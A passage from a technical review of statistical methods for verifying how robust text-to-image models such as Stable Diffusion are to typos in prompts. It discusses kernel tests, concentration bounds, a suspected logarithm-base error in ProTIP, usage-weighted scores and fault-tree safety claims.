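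Recent results with question-based checks are encouraging. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), automatic pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the majority of three human judges on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that required grounding the answer in specific evidence, simply asking the model gave 68.4% agreement, while adding the grounding step raised it to 91.5%. However, *DynEval* (2026) found that TIFA, an older question-based score, deviated substantially from human ratings. Like the CLIP score, question-based checks cover only what someone thought to ask about.

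To find shifts that the prompt does not mention, the tester has to compare the two sets of pictures with each other. Yin and colleagues do this for a chosen attribute. They use a model to label the main colour in each picture, then compare the shares of each colour in the two sets using the total variation distance. Such distances are almost always above zero, even when there is no real difference, because two random samples almost never have identical shares. In simulations with 64 pictures per set and no real difference, the average distance was 0.197, and the simplest method gave a false alarm 98% of the time. Subtracting an estimate of the distance due to chance removed most of the bias, but the false alarm rate was still 56%.

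The method that worked splits the pictures in half. It uses one half to find which colours seem to have become more or less common, and the other to check whether those changes recur. It then swaps the halves and averages the results. Accidental changes rarely recur, so false alarms fell to 5.2%, while the method still found 92.1% of the simulated real differences.

A kernel two-sample test does not need a list of attributes. It uses a function k, the kernel, that gives a high value to similar pictures. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, combines three averages:

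MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

Here X and X′ are independent pictures from the original prompt, and Y and Y′ are independent pictures from the misspelled one. Suppose the original prompt produces poodles, labradors and terriers equally often, while the misspelled one produces only poodles, and k is 1 when two pictures show the same breed and 0 otherwise. The average of k is then 1/3 for two pictures from the original prompt, 1 for two from the misspelled prompt, and 1/3 for one from each. MMD² is therefore 1/3 + 1 − 2/3 = 2/3. It would be 0 if the misspelling didn't change how often each breed appeared.

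The MMD can be used as a test, since shuffling the pictures between the two prompts gives a p-value. Zhang and colleagues' objection that a distance is not a test, which they also apply to the MMD, is therefore weak here, and the paper they cite for the MMD is titled "A kernel two-sample test". Their worry about high-dimensional data is more serious, but the tester can compare CLIP's image vectors instead of pixels. This might even catch swapped colours. *BindCLIP* cites evidence that CLIP's image vectors retain which attribute belongs to which object, and that this information is lost in the comparison with text. However, *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reports that one common version of the MMD performs poorly when two high-dimensional distributions differ only in their variance. That version could therefore miss a typo that leaves the typical picture unchanged but makes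 the pictures more or less varied.

An ordinary kernel test also checks for exact equality, so with enough pictures it will find some difference for almost any typo. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) therefore turn it into an equivalence test, in which H₀ is that the MMD is at least θ. They give two ways to calculate the boundary for rejecting H₀. The simpler one uses a normal approximation and can produce too many errors when θ or the sample is small. The other uses bootstrapping, drawing new samples from the existing data. It controls the error rate but is less likely to recognise two distributions that really are close. Bootstrapping seems the better choice here, since 60 pictures is a small sample. Liu and Gandy also suggest a way to choose θ from the data, as the smallest effect that the test can reliably handle. This would be a mistake for typos, because θ would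 then depend on how many pictures the tester could generate rather than on which changes matter to users.

Distribution-based perturbation analysis, which Rauba and colleagues designed for language models, gives both an effect size and a p-value. In one case study, they asked GPT-4 a medical question and told it to play different roles. The effects of "comedian" (0.32) and "NeurIPS reviewer" (0.28) were significant, while those of "child" (0.27) and "doctor" (0.22) were not. A role with no detectable effect can therefore still have an effect size well above zero.

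This method could miss the shift to poodles if applied to images. Two original pictures show the same breed a third of the time, and so do an original picture and one from the misspelled prompt. With the simple same-breed measure, the two sets of similarities that the method compares therefore look identical, and the effect size is zero. The MMD detects the change because it also includes the similarity of the misspelled prompt's pictures to each other. A finer measure of similarity might reveal the difference, but adding this third set of similarities would be safer.

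Rauba and colleagues also recommend stricter levels when testing many perturbations. Their default is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This suits an audit that should not raise a single false alarm, but it could make R_M far too high because the tests would miss real damage. With 400 typos, each test would have a level of 0.0125%, and a single-look test of the CLIP score with 60 pictures per prompt would miss about 82% of drops of half a standard deviation. A model that every typo damaged this much would therefore score about 0.82.

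## Bounding the probability from a limited sample

ProTIP runs the image test on a limited number of typos and uses the results to draw a conclusion about all possible typos. The share of harmless typos in a sample varies by chance. If the true share is 0.75, for example, about 10% of samples of 40 typos will show a share of 0.85 or more. ProTIP therefore subtracts an error margin from the observed share before comparing it with the requirement.

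### The pass rule

The tester starts by setting a verification target, a pair (b, σ), where b is the lowest acceptable score and 1 − σ is the required confidence. In ProTIP's experiments b is 0.8. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Draw a random typo and run the image test. Record 1 if the typo is harmless and 0 if it is an adversarial example.
2. Average the verdicts so far. After n typos, this gives the observed share μ̂ₙ.
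3. Subtract an error margin ε(σ, n), which shrinks as n grows. If μ̂ₙ − ε(σ, n) ≥ b, stop and report a pass. Otherwise, draw another typo.

If the budget runs out first, ProTIP reports a fail together with the estimated score.

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let R be the long-run share of typos that the image test accepts. (R differs from R_M to the extent that the test gives wrong verdicts, which a margin for sampling error does not cover.) If the tester chooses n in advance and the verdicts are independent, then

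Pr(|μ̂ₙ − R| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − σ, with ε = √( ln(2/σ) / (2n) ).

At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.19 for 50 typos and 0.10 for 200, so quadrupling the number of typos halves it. The inequality holds for any value of R because it allows for the worst case, R = 0.5, where verdicts vary most. The margin is therefore much wider than necessary for a model that passes nearly every typo.

### Why checking after every typo needs a wider margin

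ProTIP stops sampling as soon as the result is good enough, rather than fixing the sample size n in advance. Each check therefore adds another chance of a false pass, as with false alarms from extra looks at the pictures.

In *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 random walks with no tendency to go up or down and compared them with the line that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a 5% risk at any single step. About 25% of the walks crossed the line at least once in the first 100,000 steps. With unlimited time, all of them would cross it, and a stricter confidence level would only delay this.

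Their remedy is a margin that holds at every sample size at once. They point out that this is exactly what a tester with an arbitrary stopping rule needs, since the worst possible rule is to stop the first time the walk crosses the line. In the form that ProTIP uses, the adaptive margin is

ε(σ, n) = √( [0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/σ)/1.8] / n ).

The first term in the brackets accounts for the repeated checks. It grows slowly, from 2.34 at 100 typos to 2.75 at 10,000. None of the 1,000 simulated walks crossed the corresponding line.

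*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) used this formula to check whether classifiers treat groups of people fairly. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) applied it to the robustness of image classifiers, and ProTIP adopted it from *PRoA*.

### What a pass and a fail mean

For a given prompt, model and image test, R is a fixed number. Only the tester's draw of typos is random, so the 95% describes how often the procedure avoids a mistake, not the probability that a particular model meets the target. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 prompts and R is 0.79, just below the target, for all of them. On average, at most 50 will pass, and all of those passes will be wrong.

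A fail means only that the tester could not show, within the budget, that the model meets the target. With 400 typos at 95% confidence, the adaptive margin is 0.12, so a model needs an observed share of about 0.92 to pass. If the observed share stays at 0.85, the tester needs 2,432 typos for the model to pass, slightly more than the 2,426 that a single edit to the dog prompt can produce.

ProTIP's rule also has no way to stop early when a model is clearly bad. Bastani and colleagues and *PRoA* both use a second condition,

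μ̂ₙ + ε(σ, n) < b,

which shows that the model misses the target. With an observed share of 0.5, this condition would end the test after 64 typos, whereas ProTIP would go on to the end of its budget. It also separates models that miss the target from models that the tester could not decide about. In one experiment with 500 images, *PRoA* certified 434, rejected 52 and left 14 undecided after 10,000 samples each. Under ProTIP's rule, the last two groups would both count as fails.

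Some cases stay undecided however large the sampling budget. Bastani and colleagues prove that their procedure eventually reaches a decision unless the true value lies exactly on the threshold, but it can take a very long time when the value is close to the threshold.

### How many typos a pass takes

The smallest possible sample is the one in which every typo turns out harmless. With Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the margin must shrink to 0.2, which requires

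n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.2²) = 46.1,

or 47 typos. The adaptive margin reaches 0.2 at 146.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the tester can calculate the probabilities exactly instead. If R were 0.8 or less, the chance of 14 harmless typos in a row would be at most 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Thirteen in a row would have a chance of up to 5.5%, so 14 is the smallest number that supports the target at 95% confidence. This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If some typos are harmful, the lower bound is the value of p for which a result at least as good as the observed one has probability σ:

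Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = σ, summed from k = x to n,

where x is the number of harmless typos. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the two-sided version, which replaces σ with σ/2 and needs 17 harmless typos instead of 14.

The table compares the three methods for a target of 0.8 at 95% confidence. In the harmful-typos column, sample sizes are multiples of ten so that 10% of each is a whole number.

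| Method | All typos harmless | 10% of typos harmful | Valid if checked after every typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, one-sided | 14 | 50 | no |
| Hoeffding, two-sided | 47 | 190 | no |
| Adaptive Hoeffding, two-sided | 146 | 600 | yes |

Part of the difference arises because the margins are two-sided, while a pass needs only a lower bound. The one-sided version of the adaptive margin would reduce 146 to 136. Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from Hoeffding's allowance for the worst case.

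This allowance greatly increases the number of typos to test when the target is strict. Showing that R is at least 0.999 takes 2,995 harmless typos in a row with the exact bound, about 1.8 million with Hoeffding's inequality, and about 6.5 million with the adaptive margin.

Higher confidence, by contrast, requires relatively few extra samples, because σ appears only inside a logarithm. If every typo is harmless, reducing the risk of a false pass from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 billion raises the adaptive requirement for 0.8 from 146 typos to 427. *PRoA* found the same in practice. It counted an image as certified if at most 5% of random rotations of up to 35 degrees changed the label. For one network, 32.0% of images were certified with an error risk of 10⁻⁴, and 30.3% with a risk of 10⁻³⁰. Accepting a low confidence level to save computation therefore makes little sense. The example settings that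 Zhang and colleagues published with their code use σ = 0.3, or 70% confidence, which reduces the minimum only from 146 typos to 120.

### Natural or base-10 logarithms

The requirement of 146 typos is hard to reconcile with ProTIP's results. Zhang and colleagues report that one prompt reached the 0.8 target after 70 to 100 typos, depending on the confidence level, and that another run reached it after 78. Neither result is possible under the formula above. Even if all of the first 78 typos were harmless, the lower bound at 95% confidence would be only 0.73. With no confidence at all (σ = 1), a pass would still take at least 103 typos.

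The likely explanation is the base of the logarithm. The published formula simply has "log", which can mean either the natural logarithm or the logarithm to base 10. The theorem needs the natural one. In the proof by Bastani and colleagues, the risk of error is

σ = 24 e^(−1.8b),

where b is now the constant that sets the width of the margin. Solving for b gives ln(24/σ)/1.8, the second term in the formula.

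ProTIP's appendix, however, treats the logarithm as base 10. Zhang and colleagues' derivatives of the margin contain the factor 1/ln 10, which appears only with base-10 logarithms. They also calculate one of the derivatives at n = 2 and get the base-10 value, 0.165, where natural logarithms would give 0.380.

Base-10 logarithms also fit the reported sample sizes. At 95% confidence, they would allow a pass at these points:

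| Harmful typos so far | Earliest pass, base 10 | Earliest pass, natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 146 |
| 1 | 72 | more than 146 |
| 2 | 82 | more than 146 |
| 3 | 90 | more than 146 |
| 4 | 99 | more than 146 |

This is an inference from the published formula and figures, and one detail is evidence against it. The code's example settings allow 800 typos and include a threshold of 0.08 called "e_threshold". If sampling should end when the margin reaches this threshold, that would take 780 typos with natural logarithms and 334 with base-10 logarithms, so a limit of 800 makes more sense with natural logarithms. However, the published figures may come from different settings, and natural logarithms cannot produce a pass at 78 at any confidence level.

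The comparison with the ordinary Hoeffding inequality may also mix the two logarithm bases. Zhang and colleagues report that Hoeffding's inequality failed to verify the target with 50 typos in the run where ProTIP passed at 78. This could not happen if both calculations used the same verdicts and base-10 logarithms, because any run that satisfied the adaptive margin at 78 would also satisfy Hoeffding's at 50. It can happen if only the adaptive margin uses base 10, in which case the comparison makes the adaptive method look more efficient than it is.

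With base-10 logarithms, the margin is about a third narrower, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Putting the base-10 constant for σ = 0.05 into Bastani and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 1.64 on the risk, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. The term that accounts for repeated checks is also too small. Its coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.26 when expressed in natural logarithms, and Zhao, Zhou and colleagues prove that a coefficient below 0.5 cannot control the risk for every distribution over an unlimited number of checks.

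The reported passes may well be right. If a tester had decided in advance to use 78 typos, the exact binomial bound would support the 0.8 target at 95% confidence with up to nine harmful typos, whereas the base-10 rule allows only one. The base-10 rule is also strict enough to make up for the repeated checks. If R were exactly 0.8, the chance of a pass under this rule at σ = 0.05 at any point in the first 100 typos would be at most about 1 in 70,000. A direct calculation for yes-or-no verdicts could therefore justify the passes, although the cited theorem does not.

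### Getting a valid pass with fewer typos

The easiest improvement is to check less often and use the exact bound. If the tester plans ten checks, one after every 40 typos, and allows each a 0.5% risk of a false pass, the total risk is at most 5%. The model passes after 40 typos if at most one is harmful, or after 80 if at most six are. The tester needs only a binomial calculator and can generate the images for 40 typos in parallel.

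A tester who wants to check after every typo can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. It compares how well two values of R explain the verdicts. To compare 0.9 with 0.8, the tester starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for each harmless typo and by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for each harmful one, and reports a pass when it reaches 20. If R is 0.8 or less, the ratio does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A pass takes 26 typos if none are harmful and 90 if 10% are, compared with 146 and 600 for the adaptive margin.

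Bastani and colleagues rejected Wald's test for their own problem because it needs a gap between the two values and a known type of distribution. These objections are weaker here because the verdicts can only be 0 or 1, and the choice of 0.9 affects how soon a good model passes but not the risk of a false pass. But with that choice, if R is 0.85, the ratio tends to shrink and the model will often never pass, even though it meets the target.

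Confidence sequences avoid this choice. A confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, and with a set probability, such as 95%, all of the intervals contain the true value. The adaptive Hoeffding margin produces one, but tighter ones exist. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) built a confidence sequence for bounded quantities from a sharper inequality by Bentkus. Their sequence improved on those based on the Hoeffding, Bernstein and Bennett inequalities, including in tests where the stopping point depended on the data. ProTIP could replace its margin with such a sequence without changing anything else.

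### Methods for other kinds of failure

All of these methods count failures in random samples, so they suit targets like 0.8 better than targets like 0.999999. For very rare failures, the multi-level splitting of Webb and colleagues is more efficient. Zhao lists two similar, later methods. "Last particle" is a more efficient variant that still treats the network as a black box, and the other method uses the network's gradients to guide the sampling. None of the three is easy to apply to typos.

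Analytic methods calculate a bound from the network's weights instead of sampling its outputs. PROVEN, a 2019 method that Zhao describes, encloses a classifier's output between two linear functions of the input. A linear function of random noise is easy to analyse, so Hoeffding's inequality can then bound the probability that the noise changes the label. This avoids the uncertainty of a finite sample but requires deriving the linear functions layer by layer. For an image generator, these functions would have to remain useful through dozens of denoising steps, and the perturbation would have to be numerical noise.

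*PRoA* is the work most similar to ProTIP. It tests image classifiers against random rotations, shifts, changes of scale or colour, and blurring. Adaptive sampling works well here because each sample requires only one run of the classifier, which makes large samples practical. On ImageNet, with an error risk of 10⁻¹⁰, *PRoA* used an average of 2,420 to 9,950 samples per image, depending on the network and the transformation, and took 4 to 71 seconds.

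*PRoA* adapts its sample size to how clear the case is. Blurring damaged most images so badly that *PRoA* could usually reject them after few samples. For most other transformations, it took longer than two methods with fixed sample sizes, because its margin is wider.

*PRoA* also uses a cautious criterion, counting a change as harmless only if every class probability moves by less than half the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities. If the classifier gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.3, a rotation that raises "dog" to 0.8 counts as harmful, although the label has become more certain. The criterion therefore gives a lower bound on robustness even before sampling error is considered.

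Nazeri and colleagues study the probability that a language model's random sampling produces a rare harmful answer to a fixed prompt. When ordinary sampling finds no such answer, the exact interval for this probability starts at zero, so it does not show whether the model can produce one.

Their method uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of any beginning of an answer. The program explores beginnings that seem likely to turn harmful, using directions in the model's internal states that distinguish harmful from harmless answers. It then adds up the probabilities of the beginnings that a checker flags. If the checker is right, this sum cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, even if the search misses most harmful answers, so the bound needs no confidence level.

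In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked how to rob a bank. At one setting, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and gave an interval of 0 to 0.10 for the probability of one. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that this probability was at least 1.3 in a million. A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, because harmful answers the search has not found could account for any amount of the remaining probability.

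An image model does not provide the probability of each picture in this way, but a tester knows the probability of each typo, so the same addition would work for prompts. If a search finds five harmful replacements among the 1,025 equally likely ones for the dog prompt, the probability of failure is at least 5/1,025, or 0.49%, assuming the verdicts are correct. Adding up the probabilities of harmless typos gives a lower bound on R_M. But to prove a score of 0.8 this way, the tester would have to find 820 harmless replacements, while random sampling can support the same target at 95% confidence with as few as 14.

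## From one prompt to a whole model

A model that scores well on the dog prompt may still do poorly on a prompt with "giraffe" misspelled. To describe a whole model, a tester has to score many prompts and combine the results. The tester can average the scores, but the average depends on which prompts are included, and very different models can have the same average.

### The average over prompts

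Let Q(x) be the probability that a user asks for prompt x. The average score is

R̄ = Σ Q(x) R_M(x), summed over all prompts x,

which is the chance that a random typo in a random prompt is harmless. The idea comes from work on classifiers. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, defined the total statistical robustness metric as

E[ Pr(f(x′) ≠ y) ],

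where x′ is a random perturbation of x, and the average runs over inputs x with correct labels y. Despite the name, it is a failure rate, so lower is better. Zhao uses almost the same name for a version that counts successes and compares f(x′) with f(x) instead of y. This changes the meaning considerably. An average of ProTIP scores follows the second version, so, like a single score, it doesn't show that the pictures are any good.

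Estimating the average score takes few tests per prompt. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that one random perturbation per input was often enough, because the errors cancel out over a large dataset. The same approach should work for image models. Suppose a third of all prompts score 0.99, a third 0.90 and a third 0.50, so the average is 0.797, and the tester can test 400 typos in total. Testing 40 typos on each of ten random prompts estimates the average with a standard error of 0.07, while testing one typo on each of 400 random prompts reduces the standard error to 0.02.

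The second plan needs up to 48,000 pictures instead of 24,600, because every prompt needs its own set of originals. But it avoids the shared error from reusing the same originals for many typos. However, the tester learns almost nothing about any single prompt.

### Weighting prompts by use

Software engineers call Q the operational profile. It gives the probability that each possible input will be the next one. Suppose the three groups of prompts are familiar subjects such as "a dog", scenes with several objects, and prompts that depend on a rare word such as "okapi". Two websites use the same model, one to make greeting cards and the other to make natural history worksheets. The scores and shares are invented.

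| Kind of prompt | Score | Card site | Worksheet site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 0.99 | 80% | 20% |
| Several objects | 0.90 | 15% | 30% |
| Rare word | 0.50 | 5% | 50% |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.952** | **0.718** |

For the card site, the calculation is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.952. With the same model, typos are harmful about six times as often on the worksheet site. If the requirement is 0.8, the model meets it on the card site but not on the worksheet site.

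Weighting can change real results just as much, and in either direction. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divided the inputs of a simple classifier into 62,500 small cells and estimated the failure rate in each. The plain average over the cells was 0.0030, but weighting by use raised it to 0.0049, because the classifier made most of its mistakes where inputs were most common. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, found that weighting reduced the failure rate of a network for reading handwritten digits from 0.107 to 0.037.

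The profile also shows which failures are worth fixing. On the card site, rare words appear in 5% of prompts but account for 52% of the harmful typos. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue that testers who ignore the profile are likely to waste effort on failures that users rarely or never encounter.

The profile is harder to estimate accurately than to use. Dong and colleagues estimate it from the collected dataset, but they admit that developers often balance training data across categories, so the data may not reflect actual use. Operators of image services are in a better position to estimate it, because they can count the prompts users send without labeling them. They have to keep counting because those prompts can change. If the card site's customers start asking for okapis, the model's score will fall even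 though the model hasn't changed.

Both the weights and the scores are estimates, so the combined figure also has some error. Dong and colleagues calculate this error by assuming that the estimates are all independent. That can't be exactly right, because the weights must add up to 100%, so overestimating one means underestimating others. Their results also appear to contain a mistake. For the simple classifier, they report a failure rate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper confidence limit of 0.004899. That limit is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, their formula gives a limit of about 0.0088.

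### Failures per request

Safety engineers would ask how likely a request is to fail. Dong and colleagues define the probability of misclassification per random input as

λ = ∫ I{x causes a misclassification} Op(x) dx,

where Op is the operational profile. It is the classifier's version of the probability of failure per demand. (For software that runs continuously, such as flight control, they use failures per unit of time.)

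The complement of the average ProTIP score, 1 − R̄, is not the same quantity. It applies only to mistyped prompts, and it counts changes in the output distribution rather than bad pictures. The failures that typos add per request are

p = Σ u_k t_k (1 − R_k) h_k, summed over the kinds of prompt k,

where u_k is the share of requests of that kind, t_k is the chance that the user mistypes one, R_k is the score, and h_k is the extra chance that a harmful typo ruins the picture the user receives.

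The typing study by Dhakal and colleagues suggests a t of about 0.46 for a prompt as long as the dog prompt. If every harmful typo ruins every picture (h = 1), typos spoil 2.2% of requests on the card site and 13.0% on the worksheet site. If a harmful typo makes the ball disappear from an extra 30% of pictures, those rates fall to 0.7% and 3.9%. The same score of 0.952 can therefore correspond to one spoiled request in 45 or one in 150, depending on h.

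Using one value of t for all prompts is a simplification. Longer prompts contain more typos, and people are presumably more likely to misspell "okapi" than "dog", which would make the worksheet site's figure worse. The formula also leaves out requests that fail even when spelled correctly, perhaps because the model hasn't learned what an okapi looks like.

### What the average leaves out

A model that scores 0.90 on every prompt has the same average as one that scores 1.00 on 80% of prompts and 0.50 on the other 20%. Users whose prompts fall in that 20% will get much worse results from the second model.

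In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) therefore also report the share of inputs that meet a chosen standard. They made 100 random variations of each CIFAR-10 test image, changing every pixel value by at most 8/255, and counted the images for which a network classified at least 90%, 95% or 99% of the variations correctly. The table compares a network with ordinary training and one trained on images produced by a gradient-based attack.

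| Training | Average accuracy under noise | Images at least 90% correct | At least 95% | At least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.31% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% |
| Against an attack | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% |

The ordinary network is seven points better on average but three points worse by the strictest standard. It misclassifies 5.6% of the images even when they are clean, so noise does not explain all of its failures. It classifies roughly another 15% correctly when they are clean but gets more than 1% of each one's noisy copies wrong.

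The share of inputs that meet a standard can also mislead, because it ignores how badly the model performs on the rest. Wang, Webb and Rainforth imagine a network for medical scans that is robust to every perturbation on 80% of scans, while noise often causes errors on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that is robust to 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is completely robust on far fewer scans. If the first network misclassifies the other 20% of scans half the time under noise, it gets 10% of all noisy scans wrong, compared with 5% for the second.

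In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval for such a share for language models. Their program adds up response probabilities, as Nazeri and colleagues do, but finds both an upper and a lower limit on the probability that a response is acceptable. A prompt counts as risky if the upper limit is below 0.9. They drew 300 random prompts per task and calculated an exact binomial interval for the share that were risky. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five models, at 95% confidence. These prompts combined requests with system prompts designed to cause trouble, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

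A tester could count an image model's ProTIP passes in the same way. If 59 randomly chosen prompts all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all prompts would pass. Some prompts could pass without meeting the target. If each such prompt has at most a 5% chance of passing, the share of prompts that really meet the target is at least (0.95 − 0.05)/0.95, or 94.7%. With the exact bound, each prompt needs at least 14 typos, so the 59 tests would take up to about 99,000 pictures.

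### Between the average and the worst case

Researchers have also proposed measures that give bad cases more weight than the average does without depending entirely on the worst one. They need a loss L that records how bad each result is. Suppose ten equally likely typos lower the average CLIP score by

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 points.

The mean loss is 1 and the worst is 6. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), connect these two extremes with the q-norm,

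‖L‖_q = (E[L^q])^(1/q).

When q = 1, this is the mean loss. Raising losses to a higher power gives the larger ones more weight, and as q approaches infinity, the result approaches the worst case.

Robey and colleagues object that the value of q has no clear meaning for robustness. They prefer to say which share of perturbations to ignore. Their ρ-essential supremum is the smallest number u for which

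Pr(L > u) ≤ ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, one typo in ten may exceed the limit, so u is 2. With ρ = 0.2, u is 1. With ρ = 0, the measure excludes only perturbations with zero probability.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, comes from finance and averages the worst results instead of ignoring them. For the worst 20% of the typos, it is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. A general formula for a tail share s is

CVaR_s = min over α of { α + E[max(L − α, 0)] / s }.

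In the example, α = 2 gives the minimum. Only one loss exceeds 2, by 4 points, so the average excess over all ten typos is 0.4, and the minimum is 2 + 0.4/0.2 = 4.

Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, which Zhao lists as another option, is more cautious:

EVaR_s = min over t > 0 of (1/t) ln( E[e^(tL)] / s ).

The exponential gives large losses extra weight, so EVaR is never below CVaR for the same share. The last column of the table shows what happens if the worst typo causes a loss of 60 points instead of 6.

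| Measure | Worst loss 6 | Worst loss 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 4.8 | 47.7 |
| ρ-essential supremum, ρ = 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 4 | 31 |
| EVaR, worst 20% | 5.3 | 52.0 |
| Worst case | 6 | 60 |

The essential supremum doesn't change, because the disaster falls within the share it ignores. Ignoring that share is safe only if the cases in it don't matter.

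The choice of measure can change which model scores best. Rice and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks under pixel changes of up to 0.03. The network trained on random noise had the lowest loss at q = 1 (0.41, compared with 0.73 for a network trained against attacks) and at q = 10. At q = 100, however, its loss was higher than the attack-trained network's (1.49 compared with 0.74).

Accurate estimates are difficult when q is large because random samples rarely include the worst perturbations. For a network with ordinary training and q = 1,000, plain sampling gave an estimate of 1.2, while a method that moves towards high losses gave 5.0. A version of that method works without gradients, so it could in principle handle typos. But with the settings that Rice and colleagues used for rotations and crops, it needs about 10,000 loss evaluations per image. At 60 generated pictures per evaluation,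 one prompt would require about 600,000.

If the tester keeps only ProTIP's yes-or-no verdicts, these measures give no information about a single prompt beyond its failure probability p. Each loss is then 0 or 1, so the q-norm is p^(1/q) and CVaR is the smaller of p/s and 1. The essential supremum is 1 if p exceeds ρ and 0 otherwise.

Keeping the actual drop in the CLIP score would solve this, but chance errors, which cancel in a mean, would then inflate a tail measure. With 60 pictures per prompt and a standard deviation of 2, the measured drop has a standard error of 0.37 points. Among 400 typos with no effect, the worst apparent drop would be about 1.1 points, and the worst 5% would average about 0.75.

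Across prompts, tail measures are more useful, because 1 − R_M is already a graded loss. The worst tenth of the card site's prompts consists of all the rare-word prompts and an equal number of scenes with several objects, so it has an average score of 0.70. On the worksheet site, the worst tenth scores 0.50. Reporting that figure next to the weighted average would reveal most of what the average leaves out, at the cost of scoring prompts individually. (Developers can also train a model to reduce these tail losses.)

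### From a model score to a safety claim

Even a perfect summary of the model would not show that a product is safe, because safety depends on the whole system. For example, a typo that turns a lawn into sand is harmless on most websites. A frightening picture on a children's website does harm if a child sees it, but a filter may block it first.

Zhao writes that to make a claim about the system, engineers must first choose a measure of failure and a tolerable level for the application, then translate that level into requirements for the model. The random changes should reflect actual use, their permitted size should come from the system's specification, and "adversarial example" should mean a change that can cause the system to fail. Finally, engineers must carry the uncertainty in the model's score through to the claim about the system.

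Dong and colleagues describe a procedure for the second task. A team of experts first lists the hazards that could result if the system departed from its intended behaviour. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to each hazard. After attaching probabilities, the team can use the tree to calculate the risk of a hazard or, working backwards, how reliable each component has to be. The team counts only failures that matter for safety, such as a traffic-light classifier mistaking red for green, and leaves out those that are only a nuisance, such as mistaking green for red.

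For an image service, one branch of such a tree might look like this. A website draws colouring pages for children, and the hazard is that a child sees a frightening picture because of a typo. Four things must happen together:

- The user mistypes the prompt (0.46).
- The typo is harmful (0.048, as on the card site).
- The changed picture is frightening (0.001, an invented figure).
- The filter misses it (0.1, also invented).

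If the filter is equally good at catching all frightening pictures, the risk is about 2.2 per million requests. Halving the model's failure rate would halve the risk, but a filter that misses 1% instead of 10% would reduce it tenfold. However, safeguards may not fail independently, because a filter based on CLIP could be worse at catching the odd pictures that a CLIP encoder's errors helped to produce. If it misses half of them, the risk is 11 per million. The calculation also assumes that ordinary users aren't searching for a typo that gets past the filter.

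Parts of this chain exist, but mostly for other kinds of system.

| Step | Classifiers and robots | Text-to-image models |
|---|---|---|
| Score one input under random changes | done | done in ProTIP |
| Weight the scores by use | done, mostly with training data standing in for use | apparently not done with real usage data |
| Separate serious failures from trivial ones | done in some case studies | not done for typos, as far as the published work shows |
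| Combine the score with safeguards in a fault tree | done for a simulated underwater vehicle | no published example apparent |

Zhao considers a rigorous method for the whole chain an open problem even for classifiers, and calls for complete case studies.

Setting a tolerable level is a separate problem, for which Dong and colleagues list several principles from existing regulation. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and a new medical device in the United States must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An image service could similarly require a new model to do no worse than the one it replaces when both are tested with the same prompts, typos and number of pictures. The service would then not have to justify an absolute figure such as 0.8, but a bad model could still pass if the old one was also bad.

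## What ProTIP measured on Stable Diffusion

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with downloadable weights: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022, and SDXL-Turbo, from 2023. Version 1.5 has the same structure as 1.4 but had more training. SDXL-Turbo is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, trained to generate images in very few steps instead of many. On an average prompt, between a quarter and just over a third of random typos caused damage that ProTIP's image test could detect, and SDXL-Turbo did no better than the two older models.

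### Captions and the reference value

The prompts were random captions from MS-COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs with short English descriptions. Zhang and colleagues misspelled 10% or 20% of the words in each prompt.

To see whether ProTIP's results are accurate, one needs to know the true score. They approximated it for each prompt with a much larger experiment:

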